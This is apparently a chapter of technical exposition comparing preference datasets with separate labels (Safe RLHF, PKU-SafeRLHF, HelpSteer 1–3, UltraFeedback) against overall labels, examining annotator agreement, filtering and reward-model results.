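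The limit applies to the average, so it doesn't guarantee that each response is safe. Nine responses with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 5 have an average of −2.2, which satisfies a limit of zero. After the first round of training, the team tightened the limit from 0 to −3. It didn't have to collect overall labels again, because the trade-off between the objectives was a training setting and not part of the labels.

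Dai and colleagues repeated the cycle of labelling and training three times, labelling about 95,000 pairs at a cost of about $70,000. Human annotators judged 53.1% of the original Alpaca's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. The annotators also found the final model considerably more helpful. These results show that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

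### Agreement on separate labels and overall labels

To study the effect of separating the labels, Dai and colleagues also collected a single overall label for each pair of responses from their first round. Crowdworkers agreed with one another less often on these labels than on either of the separate ones.

| Label | Agreement in *Safe RLHF* | Agreement in BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparison | 69.00% | 62.39% |
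| Harmlessness comparison | 66.53% | 60.91% |
| Overall comparison | 61.65% | — |
| Safety flag | — | 81.68% |

The agreement rates in *Safe RLHF* correspond to kappas of 0.38 for helpfulness, 0.33 for harmlessness and 0.23 for the overall label, if each response in a pair wins half the time. None of these is high, but the differences affect how accurate a reward model can be when measured against the labels. If one response in each pair is truly better and every annotator independently picks it with the same probability, the 69.00% agreement on helpfulness implies that annotators pick the better response 81% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then match only 81% of the helpfulness labels. For the overall labels, the maximum would be 74%. The helpfulness model reached 78.1% in the first round. Dai and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a reward model trained on the overall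 labels, which would have been the most direct test of what reward models learned from the separate labels.

The BeaverTails figures are a reason for caution. Its separate labels have about the same agreement as the overall label in *Safe RLHF*, though both projects used Alpaca-7B's responses and similar instructions. The comparison is rough because the projects used different prompts, and about a quarter of the first-round prompts in *Safe RLHF* had nothing to do with safety. Still, the gap in agreement between the two projects' separate labels is about as large as the gap between separate and overall labels within *Safe RLHF*. Dai and colleagues also give no sample sizes or margins of error for their percentages.

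The rule that safe responses rank above unsafe ones may also have raised agreement on harmlessness. About 15% of the first-round pairs had one safe and one unsafe response. If *Safe RLHF* applied the BeaverTails rule and workers saw the same flags, they had to agree on all of these pairs. Their agreement on the other pairs would then be about 60%, slightly below agreement on the overall label. Workers may well have agreed on most of the mixed pairs without the rule, so this calculation doesn't prove that the rule produced harmlessness's advantage over the overall label. Helpfulness had no such rule, so its 7-point advantage is better evidence that separate labels raise agreement.

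Separating the labels also affected how often crowdworkers agreed with the researchers. For the separate labels, the researchers inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. When crowdworkers gave overall labels, average approval fell below 80%. Comparing these figures probably overstates the difference, since 90% was the minimum for accepting a batch and the figure for overall labels is an average. But one would expect a drop if crowdworkers and researchers weighed harm and helpfulness differently, as Ruth and Tomas did with accuracy and creativity.

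Agreement is higher in PKU-SafeRLHF, where crowdworkers matched the researchers 83.8% of the time and GPT-4 82.3% of the time. However, these figures combine all the kinds of label, and the crowdworkers had read GPT-4's suggestions, so they can't show whether separating the objectives helped.

### Assistants trained on one label or two

Dai and colleagues also trained an assistant on the overall labels, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. It became notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. *BeaverTails* may report figures from the same experiment, since its reward and cost models have almost exactly the same accuracies as those in *Safe RLHF*. The two papers are therefore probably not independent evidence. In *BeaverTails*, GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original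 Alpaca-7B.

| Labels used in training | Algorithm | Win rate on helpfulness | Win rate on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, plus safety flags | PPO with Lagrangian | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Helpfulness comparisons, plus 14 harm classifiers (highest probability) | PPO with Lagrangian | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Helpfulness comparisons, plus 14 harm classifiers (average probability) | PPO with Lagrangian | 69.43% | 59.07% |
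| Overall comparisons | PPO | 65.07% | 68.64% |

The model trained on overall labels trails Safe RLHF by 20 points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF repeats the comparison on three generations of Alpaca, built on Llama 1, 2 and 3. Each win rate is again measured against the model before training.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, overall label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
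|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels give better results in all six comparisons, but by much less than in BeaverTails. The gains range from 3.1 to 5.9 points on helpfulness and from 0.4 to 5.7 on harmlessness. The 0.4-point gain could easily be chance. Because neither objective got worse, the gains can't be explained by a different balance between the two, which would have improved one at the expense of the other.

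The quality of the data seems to have mattered more than the number of labels. Ji and colleagues trained the same three models on both datasets, and every win rate was lower with the separate labels from BeaverTails than with the overall labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. For Alpaca 2, the harmlessness win rate was 63.8% with BeaverTails and 88.6% with PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF, the newer dataset, had cleaner responses, more varied prompts and GPT-4's suggestions, and any of these could have contributed.

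Neither table isolates the effect of separate labels, because the runs differ in other ways too. The runs with overall labels used ordinary PPO, while those with separate labels used the Lagrangian version. The runs with separate labels also had the safety flags, which contain information that the comparisons don't, and were guided by two trained models instead of one.

Other experiments in *Safe RLHF* suggest that the algorithm matters a lot. Dai and colleagues kept both sets of labels and both trained models but replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed weight, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one. So some of the advantage in both tables could come from the Lagrangian method, which needs a separate cost score but not necessarily human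 comparisons of harmlessness.

The two runs with harm classifiers are evidence that the algorithm alone doesn't explain the results. They used the Lagrangian method and a separate safety signal, but no harmlessness comparisons. Compared with training on overall labels, they did better on helpfulness but worse on harmlessness. Adding the comparisons, through the cost model, raised the harmlessness win rate by at least 18 points. This is the best evidence in these papers that harmlessness comparisons provide information that yes/no judgments don't, although the form of the cost score also changed. The classifiers' fourteen probabilities may be a poor measure of harm, since, as Ji and colleagues note, a response with several kinds of harm isn't necessarily worse than a response with one.

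A cleaner experiment would use the same pairs and the same algorithm in two runs. The first would train a single reward model on the overall labels. The second would train two reward models on the separate labels, without the flags, and combine their scores with fixed weights estimated from the overall labels. Any difference between the results would then come from the labels. PKU-SafeRLHF contains all the data needed for this experiment.

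### How later studies used and checked the data

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly taken the two labels as given and compared ways of training on them. *PEO* (2025) uses direct preference optimization to train one model on BeaverTails' helpfulness labels and another on its harmlessness labels, so the labels are evidently useful without Lagrangian training. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares several methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, including Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, 2025) extends the design to models that process images. These studies vary the algorithm, so they can't measure how training on an overall label would have compared.

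These papers also tend to evaluate their results with the Peking team's own models. *PEO* and *Preference Vectors* use the released reward and cost models as judges, as does *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which flips the sign of the cost so that a higher score means a safer response. A judge trained on these labels will reward any mistake that the annotators made consistently. *Reward-free Alignment* partly addresses this by using GPT-5.1 as a second judge.

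Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, trained small models on two sets of labels with almost the same algorithm. One set was about 70,000 human-labelled pairs from the Peking data. The other was up to 11 times smaller and used automatic safety and helpfulness scorers, with prompts that exploited each model's current weaknesses. Models trained on the automatic labels were 17.1% safer on prompts designed to provoke harm. Both sets had separate labels for safety and helpfulness, so the comparison suggests only that well-chosen prompts can make up for a much smaller dataset.

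*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness, and on both. The model trained on both often fell well short of the specialized ones, which supports keeping separate models. However, it learned from a mixture of the two kinds of label, which is different from learning from an annotator's overall verdict. The harmlessness model also beat the helpfulness model on several helpfulness tests that penalize misleading or poor answers, including a test of factuality, so a label for one objective can evidently teach a reward model about another.

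The flags are worth keeping because the harmlessness label marks the *safer* response, which may still be dangerous. In an audit reported in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini examined 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe response that was preferred to an unsafe one. A developer who trains on the comparisons alone would therefore often teach a model to produce the milder of two harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini may be stricter than the human annotators were, but the audit also describes a pair whose flags appear to be swapped. The response flagged "safe" gives advice on hiding a licence plate to steal petrol, while the one flagged "unsafe" gives none.

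Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give a much more favourable estimate. Their software flagged 1.44% of labels as suspicious in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 38.97% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. However, the PKU-SafeRLHF label they tested was the severity level of a single response, which GPT-4 had helped to assign. They didn't test the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where human agreement had been lowest, so the low figure doesn't show that separate labels are more reliable.

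## Five ratings per response: the HelpSteer datasets

The Peking datasets separated safety from helpfulness but kept accuracy, informativeness and conciseness together in one helpfulness label. The HelpSteer series, from the chip company NVIDIA, rates aspects of helpfulness separately. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing preference data don't show what makes one response more helpful than another, so a model can learn to favour long responses just because annotators often chose them. For HelpSteer, annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

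### What each rating means

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used the same attributes for a second dataset and published its annotation guidelines, which define every point on each scale. These are the two ends:

| Attribute | A rating of 0 | A rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "completely missed the essence of what the user wanted" | "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for" |
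| Correctness | Everything is false, or the response doesn't attempt the task | Accurate, with no necessary details missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear and consistent |
| Complexity | A child could understand it | "An expert in the field or area could have written the response" |
| Verbosity | "the most concise it can be" | Particularly long or wordy for what the prompt asked |

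The complexity and verbosity ratings describe a response but don't measure its quality. A lawyer may want a response rated 4 for complexity, while a child needs one rated 0. Unlike the other four ratings, helpfulness is an overall label in the form of a number, since the guidelines call it an "overall quality rating". Correctness is broader than accuracy, since a response also loses points for leaving out details or part of the task.

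One example in the guidelines quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The ratings show that both were correct and that the second was wordier than the question needed.

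The five attributes don't include creativity. Open Assistant, an earlier dataset made by volunteers, had ratings for creativity and humour, but Wang and colleagues argued that these qualities help in a story and are useless or harmful in a task such as classifying text. In Open Assistant's data, the correlation with overall quality was 0.34 for creativity and −0.10 for humour. A HelpSteer annotator who loved the story about the Earth's shadow could therefore reward its charm only through the helpfulness rating. The HelpSteer2 guidelines included a pass/fail judgment of safety, but NVIDIA excluded unsafe content from the dataset, so it contains no trade-offs between safety and other qualities.

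### Three to five annotators, and half the annotations discarded

For the first HelpSteer, one 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and each response received ratings from one annotator. The dataset has 37,120 rated responses. Rating responses individually kept the work manageable, because four responses need four sets of ratings, while judging every pair would take six comparisons, and the difference grows quickly with more responses.

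HelpSteer2 is smaller, with two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and the two responses always came from different sources. But Wang and colleagues put much more work into each rating. At least three annotators rated each response, and if their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it too.

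Each annotator rated both responses to a prompt, one after the other. Wang and colleagues had found that this produced better calibrated scores, because an annotator who sees that one response is much better than the other is likely to reflect the difference in the scores. The ratings are therefore partly comparative, though each one describes a single response.

NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, then discarded about half of the annotations. For each sample, they kept only the three annotations that agreed most closely, and they dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, they removed the roughly 10% of samples where the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

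### Agreement on each attribute

*HelpSteer2* reports quadratic weighted kappa at three stages. The "improvements" include clearer instructions and most of the discarding, and the last column shows kappa after the final filter on helpfulness.

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
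| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Keeping only the closest annotations raises kappa even if nobody's judgment improves. Suppose five annotators rate a response 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. They disagree, but the three closest ratings are 3, 4 and 4. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this effect can be, using annotators' comparisons of the same responses. Keeping the three closest judgments of each pair and dropping the pairs on which these still differed widely raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. This rise was larger than the one for helpfulness ratings and involved no new instructions or training for the annotators.

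The initial figures therefore better show how much ordinary annotators agree, while the final ones describe the labels that were kept. Some of the discarded ratings were surely mistakes, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others may have been legitimate differences of opinion. A reward model trained on the final dataset can't learn from those differences.

Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly all the responses were coherent. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, about half that of helpfulness. With ratings this similar, much of the agreement counts as chance. Each released rating averages three annotators' ratings, so the final kappas and standard deviations imply a typical (root-mean-square) gap between two annotators of 0.86 to 0.95 points on all five attributes. Annotators were therefore about as far apart on helpfulness as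 on coherence, but a gap of that size lowers kappa less on an attribute where responses differ a lot.

The definitions probably contributed too. Early on, annotators were unsure whether coherence covered the earlier turns of a conversation. An annotator can look up whether a statement is correct, but has to judge verbosity by how long a response the user expected, and complexity by guessing how much education a reader would need.

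### Why correctness and helpfulness almost coincide

Separate attribute ratings are most useful when they differ, but in both datasets correctness closely followed helpfulness. The table gives Pearson correlations with helpfulness, where 1 means two ratings rise and fall exactly in proportion and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
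| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise for correctness to the stronger models that wrote HelpSteer2's responses. Because nearly every response was coherent, they argue, factual errors became the main thing that could make one unhelpful. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the 0.943 figure is specific to these prompts and responses. The figure would probably be lower for poems or bedtime stories, because a story can be free of errors and still be dull.

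The definitions of correctness and helpfulness also overlap. A response that ignores the request should get a 0 for correctness because it didn't attempt the task, and a 0 for helpfulness because it didn't address what the user wanted. If the correctness scale had covered only whether statements were true, an accurate answer to the wrong question would have scored high on correctness and low on helpfulness.

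The annotators' errors seem to have raised the correlation further. Two annotators' helpfulness ratings have a kappa of 0.79, so the mean of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.92 by the standard Spearman–Brown formula. The figure for correctness is the same. If errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the averages would correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were identical. The actual correlation is higher, so annotators who overrated a response's correctness must have tended to overrate its helpfulness too. The calculation is rough, but discarding dissenting annotations inflates kappa, so the true ceiling is probably lower than 0.92.

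These related errors could equally come from a halo effect or from honest mistakes. Ines believed the story about the Earth's shadow, so she would sincerely rate it high for correctness and then find it helpful for that reason. In HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated every attribute. Giving the two attributes to different annotators would remove both kinds of error and show how much of the correlation remained.

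Whatever the cause, the helpfulness and correctness ratings add little information to each other. The difference between a response's two ratings has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points. Correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness, and part of the remaining 11% is noise. The first HelpSteer dataset has a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and that each contributes significantly in the statistical sense. But correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness. The other three attributes together add only about 0.3 percentage points, which can be statistically significant in a dataset of 37,120 responses without mattering much.

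Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, but length may still have affected annotators' ratings. In the pop song example, the shorter answer was better. In another example from NVIDIA's guidelines, about photosynthesis, the longer response was preferred, partly because it had additional facts. If extra length helps about as often as it hurts, the correlation will be close to zero even though length affects many judgments. Researchers can look for this effect if each response has a separate verbosity rating, but not if it has only an overall rating.

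### What removing an attribute did

NVIDIA used the ratings for SteerLM, a method that trains a language model to write responses with whatever ratings a user requests. A user who requests the highest ratings for helpfulness and correctness, for example, should get a helpful and correct answer. In the first paper, Wang and colleagues tried to measure what each attribute contributed by training one model with all the attributes and others with one attribute missing. They tested helpfulness with MT Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, and factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions.

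| Attribute left out | MT Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 |

Leaving out correctness reduced the MT Bench score most, which suggests that the correctness ratings added useful information despite their similarity to the helpfulness ratings. The TruthfulQA score rose when helpfulness was left out, and Wang and colleagues concluded that models trained only to be helpful may be less correct than they could be. This conclusion is hard to rely on, because leaving out verbosity lowered the TruthfulQA score more than leaving out correctness did, though verbosity has no obvious connection with truth. Differences of this size may have little to do with the content of the missing label.

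SteerLM also gave control over the style of a response, which a single overall label doesn't. Turning up the verbosity setting increased the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters. The complexity setting had a weaker effect, raising the reading level by about half a school year, from 8.5 to 9.1.

### A reward model with five outputs

For *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA trained regression reward models that predict all five ratings. Each is a large language model with an extra layer that turns the internal representation at the end of a response into five numbers. Training minimizes the squared difference between these numbers and the annotators' ratings. ArmoRM, another reward model with several outputs, was also trained partly on NVIDIA's ratings.

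Suppose the model predicts 3.5, 3.8, 3.9, 1.2 and 2.6 for the wordier answer about the pop song, which has ratings of 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, so the average loss is 0.14. Most of the loss comes from helpfulness and verbosity, so training would adjust those two predictions most.

The predictions keep the meaning of the original scale, so a 4 for helpfulness means a perfectly helpful response, whatever the prompt. A developer can use them to remove every training example below a chosen rating. A Bradley–Terry model's scores have no such meaning, and those from NVIDIA's best one ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on a set of test responses.

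To choose between responses, developers must still combine the five numbers. The 70-billion-parameter model used this weighted sum:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

With the annotators' ratings, "No" scores 7.6 and the full sentence scores 6.7. Wang and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the values that did best on a benchmark, so the weights do not describe anyone's priorities. For a larger model, the search gave helpfulness a weight of only 0.3. When two attributes are nearly identical, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the ranking, so you can't tell from the weights which of them matters more.

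Wang and colleagues claim that predicting verbosity separately keeps a reward model from scoring verbosity as quality. They argue that a model trained on simple comparisons may learn to reward length, since longer responses tend to be more helpful. A model that must also predict verbosity has to represent length and quality separately. If its score still favours wordy responses, the developer can subtract some of the predicted verbosity, as the formula above does.

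The argument is reasonable, but *HelpSteer2* doesn't test it by training the same model without the verbosity ratings and checking whether it favours longer responses. In any case, verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness in the data, so even training on helpfulness alone would have done little to make the model reward it. NVIDIA also left verbosity and complexity out of the weighted sum when it used the reward model to train assistants by reinforcement learning.

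### RewardBench scores and the quality of the labels

The benchmark behind these weights was RewardBench, in which a reward model must give the better of two responses the higher score. NVIDIA's largest model took first place in June 2024 with 92.0%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) described the benchmark as "no longer relevant", because the top models exceeded 95% and some pairs contained giveaways, such as different formatting for correct and incorrect answers to maths questions.

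The scores can still be used to compare datasets. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on four of them.

| Training data | Kind of label | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five ratings, at least three annotators | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant | Ratings and rankings by volunteers | 79.1% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | One comparison per pair | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer | Five ratings, one annotator | 66.1% |

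HelpSteer2 gave the best results and HelpSteer the worst, although both use the same five attributes. HelpSteer had more rated responses, but one annotator rated each, and all of them came from a single, weaker model. HelpSteer did worse than Anthropic's single comparisons. As with BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, the quality of the data mattered more than the number of labels per response.

### A matched test of ratings and comparisons

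*HelpSteer2-Preference* supplied both ratings and preferences for the same responses, which are needed to compare the two label formats fairly. After rating the two responses to a prompt, the HelpSteer2 annotators also said which was better, on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained why. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

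In its guidelines, NVIDIA told annotators to prioritise following instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to settle trade-offs in favour of whichever was higher on the list. Under these rules, Ruth and Tomas should usually reach the same verdict whatever their own priorities, because NVIDIA had in effect already chosen the weights.

Overall preferences had a 0.90 correlation with the difference in helpfulness ratings, which is unsurprising when the same person has just rated both responses. But when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The preferences therefore add information to the ratings, since two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good.

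Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, always starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tried three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. The most successful multiplies the usual loss by the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen response 1 point below the rejected one, the loss is 1.31 for a slight preference and 3.94 for a strong one. Mistakes on strong preferences therefore influence training the most.

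| Labels used in training | Method | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| All five ratings | Regression | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness rating only | Regression | 93.0% |
| Overall preference, direction only | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Overall preference, with strength | Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness rating, then overall preference with strength | Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

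The model trained only on helpfulness scored 0.6 points higher on RewardBench than the five-output model, so there is no sign that the four extra ratings helped the model pick the better response. The five-output model had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues tuned its weights on RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 for each attribute. The helpfulness model needed no weights. The gap could easily be chance, and the five-output model did slightly better in the one category of four that tests the choice between good and very good responses.

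This is the closest thing in NVIDIA's work to a direct test of separate labels against an overall one, because the helpfulness rating is an overall rating. But the test has an important limit because RewardBench tests only whether a model picks the better response in each pair, and each pair has one right answer. It doesn't measure whether the model can predict that a response is correct but wordy, or adapt to a user who wants simple language. A developer would want the other four ratings for those uses.

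Training on ratings and training on comparisons also gave about the same accuracy, at 93.0% and 92.7%, although the comparisons provided less training data. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with contradictory or near-tied preferences, which left 6,766 for training, while the regression models learned from the larger set of ratings. Discarding pairs seems to have improved accuracy. When they kept the pairs with widely differing judgments, the accuracy of their combined model fell from 93.7% to 92.7%, and when they also used every annotation instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3%.

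The combined model first learned to predict helpfulness and then trained on the preferences. To test whether the improvement came from the extra training or the new labels, Wang and colleagues repeated the second step with pairs made from the old ratings. Accuracy was then 92.9%, no better than before the second step. The comparisons evidently contained information that the ratings lacked, probably including preferences between responses with equal ratings.

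The written reasons were less useful for training. A model that learned to write a reason before choosing a winner scored 88.1%, against 90.0% for a similar model that learned only to name the winner. But the reasons give some idea of what influenced the annotators. A language model checked which attributes the reasons discussed and found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. This order resembles the priorities in the guidelines, so it may reflect NVIDIA's instructions as much as the annotators' own values.

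### HelpSteer3: one preference and a reason

In its third dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA no longer published ratings alongside the preferences. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, each with an overall preference on the same six-step scale and a one- or two-sentence reason. More than 6,400 annotators took part, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Weighted kappa was 0.89 after filtering similar to that used for the previous dataset.

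The main text of *HelpSteer3-Preference* does not explain why the dataset provides a single preference without separate ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to an explanation, saying that training on helpfulness alone is simpler because it avoids combining five attributes that may conflict. However, that remark concerns training, not which labels to collect.

The annotators still rated all five attributes, now from 1 to 5, before they chose the better response. The new guidelines defined helpfulness as a rating that "accounts for all other axes" and listed it last, where HelpSteer2 had listed it first. They also tied the preference to helpfulness; "much better", for example, called for a difference of at least 2 points. Considering correctness and clarity before forming an overall judgment may reduce the halo effect, but a strong correlation between the attributes and helpfulness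 would now partly result from the instructions.

The reward models trained on these preferences provide a better test of the worry about length. Wang and colleagues tested them on RM-Bench, a newer benchmark with short and long versions of the same correct and incorrect answers. A model trained on the English data preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect answer was long, the rate fell to 59.8%. For a model trained on the multilingual data, it fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Training on overall preferences can make a reward model confuse length with quality, but doesn't always. Both models learned from the same kind of label, so the difference must come from the data. The comparison included no model trained on separate verbosity ratings, and NVIDIA's earlier claim for such ratings remains untested.

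The programming data show more clearly how a single preference can hide separate judgments. NVIDIA asked annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed accepted style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on these preferences did poorly on programming questions where only correctness counted. On JudgeBench, another benchmark, it chose the correct answer 54.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on the science data. Wang and colleagues suspect the emphasis on style was responsible. If so, a developer who cared only about working code would want to train on correctness alone. The annotators rated correctness separately, but the preference dataset doesn't include those ratings.

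## Four ratings written by a model: UltraFeedback

NVIDIA paid at least three people to rate each response in HelpSteer2. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead, which made it affordable to label 255,864 responses, about 12 times as many. GPT-4 rated each response separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Many developers never see these ratings, because a popular version of the dataset replaces them with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

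### What GPT-4 rated

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. To vary the responses further, the researchers gave each model an instruction that favoured one quality. One instruction for honesty was to express doubt with words such as "perhaps" and "I guess".

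GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects.

| Aspect | What a good response does |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Does what the user asked, within any limits on style or format |
| Truthfulness | Fits the prompt and known facts, and doesn't contradict itself |
| Honesty | Sounds confident where the model knows the answer and uncertain where it doesn't |
| Helpfulness | Gives useful and correct information |

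A response can be honest without being truthful. For example, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but please check" is false, but it is honest about the doubt. The aspects also overlap, since a factual mistake should lower the ratings for both truthfulness and helpfulness. None of the four aspects covers creativity or safety, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include any conversations about safety.

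GPT-4 received a written description of every point on each aspect's scale. It rated all four responses to a prompt in one reply and gave a reason for each rating. In a separate query that didn't show these ratings, it read a single response, wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Because UltraFeedback has aspect ratings and a separate overall score for the same responses, it is suitable for estimating how much weight GPT-4 gave each aspect.

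One published example suggests that the aspects were hard to keep apart. A user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 gave two long answers a 5 for instruction-following and a shorter one a 4, on the grounds that it "could provide more detail". The user hadn't asked for detail, so this looks more like a judgment of thoroughness, or a halo effect. (GPT-4 had written the shorter answer itself.)

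To compare GPT-4 with people, Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as two students agreed with each other (56.1%). Since chance agreement is about 33%, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.40 and 0.34. But these were overall comparisons, and only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4's ratings for a single criterion, such as honesty, match a person's.

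### Four ratings become one label

Hugging Face turned UltraFeedback into pairs of responses to train Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot. For each prompt, it used the highest-scoring of the four responses as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Pairs like these can be built using either the average of the four ratings or GPT-4's separate overall score.

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence answer about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A gives the right time in two clear sentences but confidently adds a false reason. Response B is accurate and makes clear which points are uncertain, but it is three paragraphs long.

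| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |

B has the higher average, so it becomes the chosen response. Another prompt might have two responses, C rated 4, 4, 4 and 4, and D rated 4, 4, 4 and 3. Their averages are also 4.00 and 3.75. Binarization gives both pairs the same kind of label, and the gap between the averages is 0.25 in both. But C is at least as good as D on every aspect, while the choice between A and B depends on what the user cares about.

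Giving every aspect the same weight isn't neutral either, because the choice of aspects affects how much each quality counts. Truthfulness and honesty are related, so B's care with facts counts twice. If Cui and colleagues had left out honesty, A would have averaged 4.00 and B 3.67, and A would have been the chosen response.

Cui and colleagues compared the two kinds of score by training one reward model on the averages and another on the overall scores, each mixed with the same three outside datasets. The averages gave 71.0% accuracy across four sets of human preferences, and the overall scores gave 69.9%. Most of the difference came from one test set, WebGPT, where the averages gave 65.2% and the overall scores 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating separate aspects may be more precise, or that GPT-4 may have been more consistent because it saw four responses side by side. The experiment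 can't distinguish between these explanations. An average of four ratings can also take 17 different values and the overall score only 10, so the averages leave fewer ties. Both reward models learned a single score per response, so the experiment compared two ways to make an overall label.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar small advantage for the averages when Llama 3.1 8B was trained with direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate was 16.6% with labels from the averages and 14.4% with labels from the overall scores.

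Recent work often ignores the four ratings. *CleanRM* (2026) uses only the overall score, as do Pan and colleagues, who label a response positive if its score is above the training-set median. Under that rule, the best and worst responses to an easy prompt can both be labeled positive.

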